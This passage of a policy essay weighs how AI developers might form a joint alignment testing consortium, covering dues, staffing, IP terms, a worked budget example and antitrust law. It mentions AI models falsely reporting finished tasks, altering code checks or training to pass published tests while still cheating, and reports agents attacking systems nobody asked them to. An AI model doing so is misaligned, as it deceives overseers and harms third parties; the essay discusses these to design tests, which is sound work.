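Most of SEMATECH's members refused to share their manufacturing processes, and AI developers would probably refuse to share how they train their models. C-Path built shared tools from placebo patients' records, which revealed little about the companies' drugs. The closest equivalent in AI is a test for bad behaviour, such as whether a model falsely reports that it has finished a task. Every developer needs such tests, and a test is more convincing if it has found problems in several companies' models. Developers could share tests and records of failures while keeping their models' weights, training data and training methods private.

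The Structural Genomics Consortium's ban on patents would do little to settle ownership in an alignment consortium, because AI developers protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. imec's terms fit better. All members could use the consortium's general results, while a developer that changed its training after a bad score could keep the details private. The contract would also have to protect background, the intellectual property that members bring to the project, which here would mainly be the models they made available for testing. Universities brought as little background as possible to the Innovative Medicines Initiative, partly because companies' access rights had no time limit. Access to a model should therefore end on a fixed date.

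SEMATECH's dues, a percentage of sales with a minimum and a maximum, are a reasonable starting point for funding. Developers may prefer to contribute computing time, but a company that owns its data centres can put almost any price on that time. A government could match the dues, but the members should be able to keep the consortium going without government money, since Natcast closed within weeks of losing its federal funding.

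Staffing involves a harder trade-off. SEMATECH's assignees were good at taking results back to their employers, but an assignee who has tested a rival's unreleased model can take that knowledge back too. The Structural Genomics Consortium hires its own scientists. An alignment consortium could do the same for work on members' models, though it would struggle to match what developers pay their best researchers. It could use assignees to help write tests and explain them to their employers.

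SEMATECH's history is also relevant to who should be allowed to join. It turned away NEC and later admitted foreign companies because it needed them. An alignment consortium of American developers would have a similar reason to involve Chinese developers, since an unsafe model is dangerous no matter who built it. In 2004 SEMATECH opened some of its projects to a wider group of companies but kept its most advanced research for full members. An alignment consortium could likewise share its finished tests with outsiders without giving them access to members' models.

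The planned standards authority already faces complaints about membership. According to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of openly available models are not expected to be in the authority's first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry fear that competitors will have no say in standards that later apply to them.

### An example of a joint testing team

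Suppose six developers set up a team to test whether models cheat, for example by altering the checks on code they have written. Each developer pays 0.1 per cent of its annual AI revenue, with a minimum of $2 million and a maximum of $15 million. The figures are invented.

| Annual AI revenue of each member | Number of members | Dues for each | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 2 | $15 million | 0.05% |
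| $8 billion | 2 | $8 million | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 2 | $2 million | 0.2% |

Dues total $50 million a year. About $30 million pays for 60 permanent staff, $15 million for computing, and $5 million for security and administration. Each member also sends three assignees at its own expense. The smallest members pay the largest share of their revenue, as they did at SEMATECH, but each of them gets the results of $50 million of research for $2 million.

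The members agree on these terms:

1. Before a member releases a major model, the permanent staff can test it for 30 days over a secure connection. They never receive the weights, and assignees do not see other companies' unreleased models.
2. The member gets its full results. The others see only the scores, without names, as in SEMATECH's blind benchmarking.
3. Members can use new tests immediately. The team publishes its methods and half of the test cases within 60 days, unless a committee that includes outside experts decides that publication would help people misuse AI.
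4. The team keeps the other half secret, even from members, and regularly replaces it.

Keeping half of the test situations secret shows whether a developer has fixed the problem or only trained its model to pass the test. Suppose the team writes 1,000 situations in which a model could cheat and publishes 500 of them. A developer trains its next model until it cheats in only 10 of the published situations, or 2 per cent. If the model still cheats in 70 of the secret ones, or 14 per cent, the published score greatly understates how often it cheats.

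With only six members, companies could often guess which score belonged to whom, especially just after one of them released a model. The testing schedule would also be sensitive because it would reveal when a member planned to launch a model, so the permanent staff would have to keep it from the other members.

### Whether developers need a consortium

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms do more research when they plan it jointly, provided spillovers are large. The model is about research that cuts production costs, so it is only a rough guide to alignment research. But alignment research probably has large spillovers, since developers publish much of it and a serious accident at one company would hurt the others.

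By September 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the attack and urges every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. A company acting alone has too little reason to pay for research that would mainly prevent accidents elsewhere.

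A joint team could also find problems that a developer's own staff miss, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they ran their own tests on each other's models. Customers and governments would have more reason to trust a test that no single developer had designed to suit its own model.

Good methods can also spread without a consortium. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it, and job candidates favour the companies with the best practices. A consortium could weaken this competition, because a company gets less credit for joint work. Amodei's company, Anthropic, recruits partly on its reputation for safety, so he has an interest in this view, but the mechanism is plausible.

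A consortium could also do harm. It would take scarce researchers out of the companies, where they are closest to the models. If every developer relied on the same tests, they could all miss the same problem. A consortium might reassure the public more than it should. The Chinese news report on the planned standards authority quotes someone involved with the Frontier Model Forum who thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern without solving the problem.

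These objections are stronger against a large laboratory that would try to do alignment research for the whole industry than against a small testing team. Publication spreads finished methods well, but companies have little reason to publish embarrassing failures, and rivals cannot test a model that its developer has not released.

### Where chips and drugs are a poor guide

Alignment methods are often much closer to the product than the map shared by the SNP Consortium's members, which none of them could sell as a drug. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method, which then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably would also help a developer win customers. Members of an alignment consortium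 therefore cannot decide what to share simply by asking whether it counts as alignment research. Tests are easier to share than training methods, although a company can also use a test to improve its product.

Drug consortia could often avoid disputes over access by publishing everything, but some findings about AI are too dangerous to publish. The non-profit SecureBio used money from the AI Safety Fund to write 322 questions that measure whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. It makes the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Another grant recipient wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons and was still reviewing the risks of releasing them in late 2025. The Forum has proposed three levels of disclosure for biological tests: public, shared among trusted experts, and private. Published alignment tests may also end up in the training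 data of later models, which may then recognise them.

The pace of AI is an even bigger difference. Two American drug consortia each took at least 18 months to get started. OpenAI and Anthropic needed only a few months for their exercise, but by the time they published the results in August 2025, OpenAI had already released GPT-5. A consortium that negotiated a new contract for each project would usually study old models. A permanent team with its own budget could respond faster, which is a reason to copy the Structural Genomics Consortium's staffing instead of the Innovative Medicines Initiative's separate projects.

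Finally, equipment suppliers and a regulator helped turn the chip and drug consortia's results into common practice. Suppliers built SEMATECH's improvements into machines that every chip maker bought, and companies used C-Path's simulator knowing that the FDA had endorsed it. AI developers, however, write most of their own training software, and no American regulator has to approve a model before its release.

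Partial substitutes are beginning to appear. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a respected joint test could become an accepted way to comply. Six American companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. If the same evaluators work at several developers, they could spread good tests much as suppliers spread better machines.

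### Antitrust law and joint research

American antitrust law treats joint research much more favourably than agreements to slow development. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks the National Cooperative Research Act, as Congress extended it in 1993, could cover a well-drafted safety collaboration. Courts would then apply the rule of reason, and members that had notified the government would not face triple damages. The testing team in the example above looks like a good candidate, provided members do not use it to share prices or release plans.

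The main problem for joint research is uncertainty. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit. Felstead suggests that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. That is possible, but both companies also had commercial and security reasons not to share unreleased models.

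The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies have since asked for comments on new ones, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked them to include a safe harbour, a description of conduct they would not challenge, for work on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics pointed out that the harm from legal doubt is hard to see because the collaborations it prevents never happen.

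Felstead suggests two further ways to reduce the doubt. Congress could copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Or developers could describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for its view, a procedure called a business review. The second option requires no new law and would suit a joint testing team, which could submit its contract before starting work.

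Some people think antitrust law is already blocking useful cooperation. Just Security attributes to fear of antitrust law a lack of joint action against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of someone else's. But news reports in April 2026 described American developers sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, so the fear has not stopped all such cooperation.

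Others worry about companies left out. ProMarket criticised Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 large firms access to an advanced Anthropic model so that they could secure their systems. It warned that rivals without access would be at a disadvantage and that the members' private exchanges might lead them to compete less. Publishing tests quickly, or licensing them to anyone, would answer much of the concern about rivals without access. The concern about weaker competition among members is harder to dismiss, since several memory chip makers took part in research ventures and also fixed prices.

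### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Rivals that agree to delay new models are restricting what they offer customers, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. In a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until everyone had dealt with the danger. According to an article in Lawfare, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that decides on its own to pause has made no agreement, so it faces little legal risk.

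A promise in OpenAI's charter falls between these cases. OpenAI says it will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival's project and start helping it if the rival comes close to building AI with general human abilities first. Felstead thinks keeping this promise could amount to an illegal agreement, because the rival would presumably have to consent to the help. The National Cooperative Research Act would not protect such an agreement, because it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes amending the Act to allow restrictions that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review.

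The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. In the first of the two essays, he accepted that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions between competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down but said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies did not need an exemption to coordinate on safety.

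Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems if Lehane mainly meant testing, standards and shared information, while Amodei also meant limits on progress. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to copy American models. As described in September, the exemption would help with sharing information but not with an agreement to slow down.

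Europe has no equivalent waiver, as Constantin notes, because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. It automatically exempts some joint research between competitors, but only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, which the leading AI developers would probably exceed.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and seek triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and cites no internal documents. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, but does not claim that the companies' safety concerns are false.

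The suit is about pace, so a joint testing team would not face the same accusation just for doing research. But if the team's members also discussed when to release their models, plaintiffs could argue that the developers made their agreement there. Developers would face less legal risk if they kept the team separate from any talks about slowing down.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about developers that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common view was that such developers need no antitrust exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against a loss of competition, citing a case in which the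 Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not say how many experts gave each answer, and it did not ask about joint research.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is more hostile and calls the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse". That criticism applies less to a research-only consortium, because existing law lets it limit its risk.
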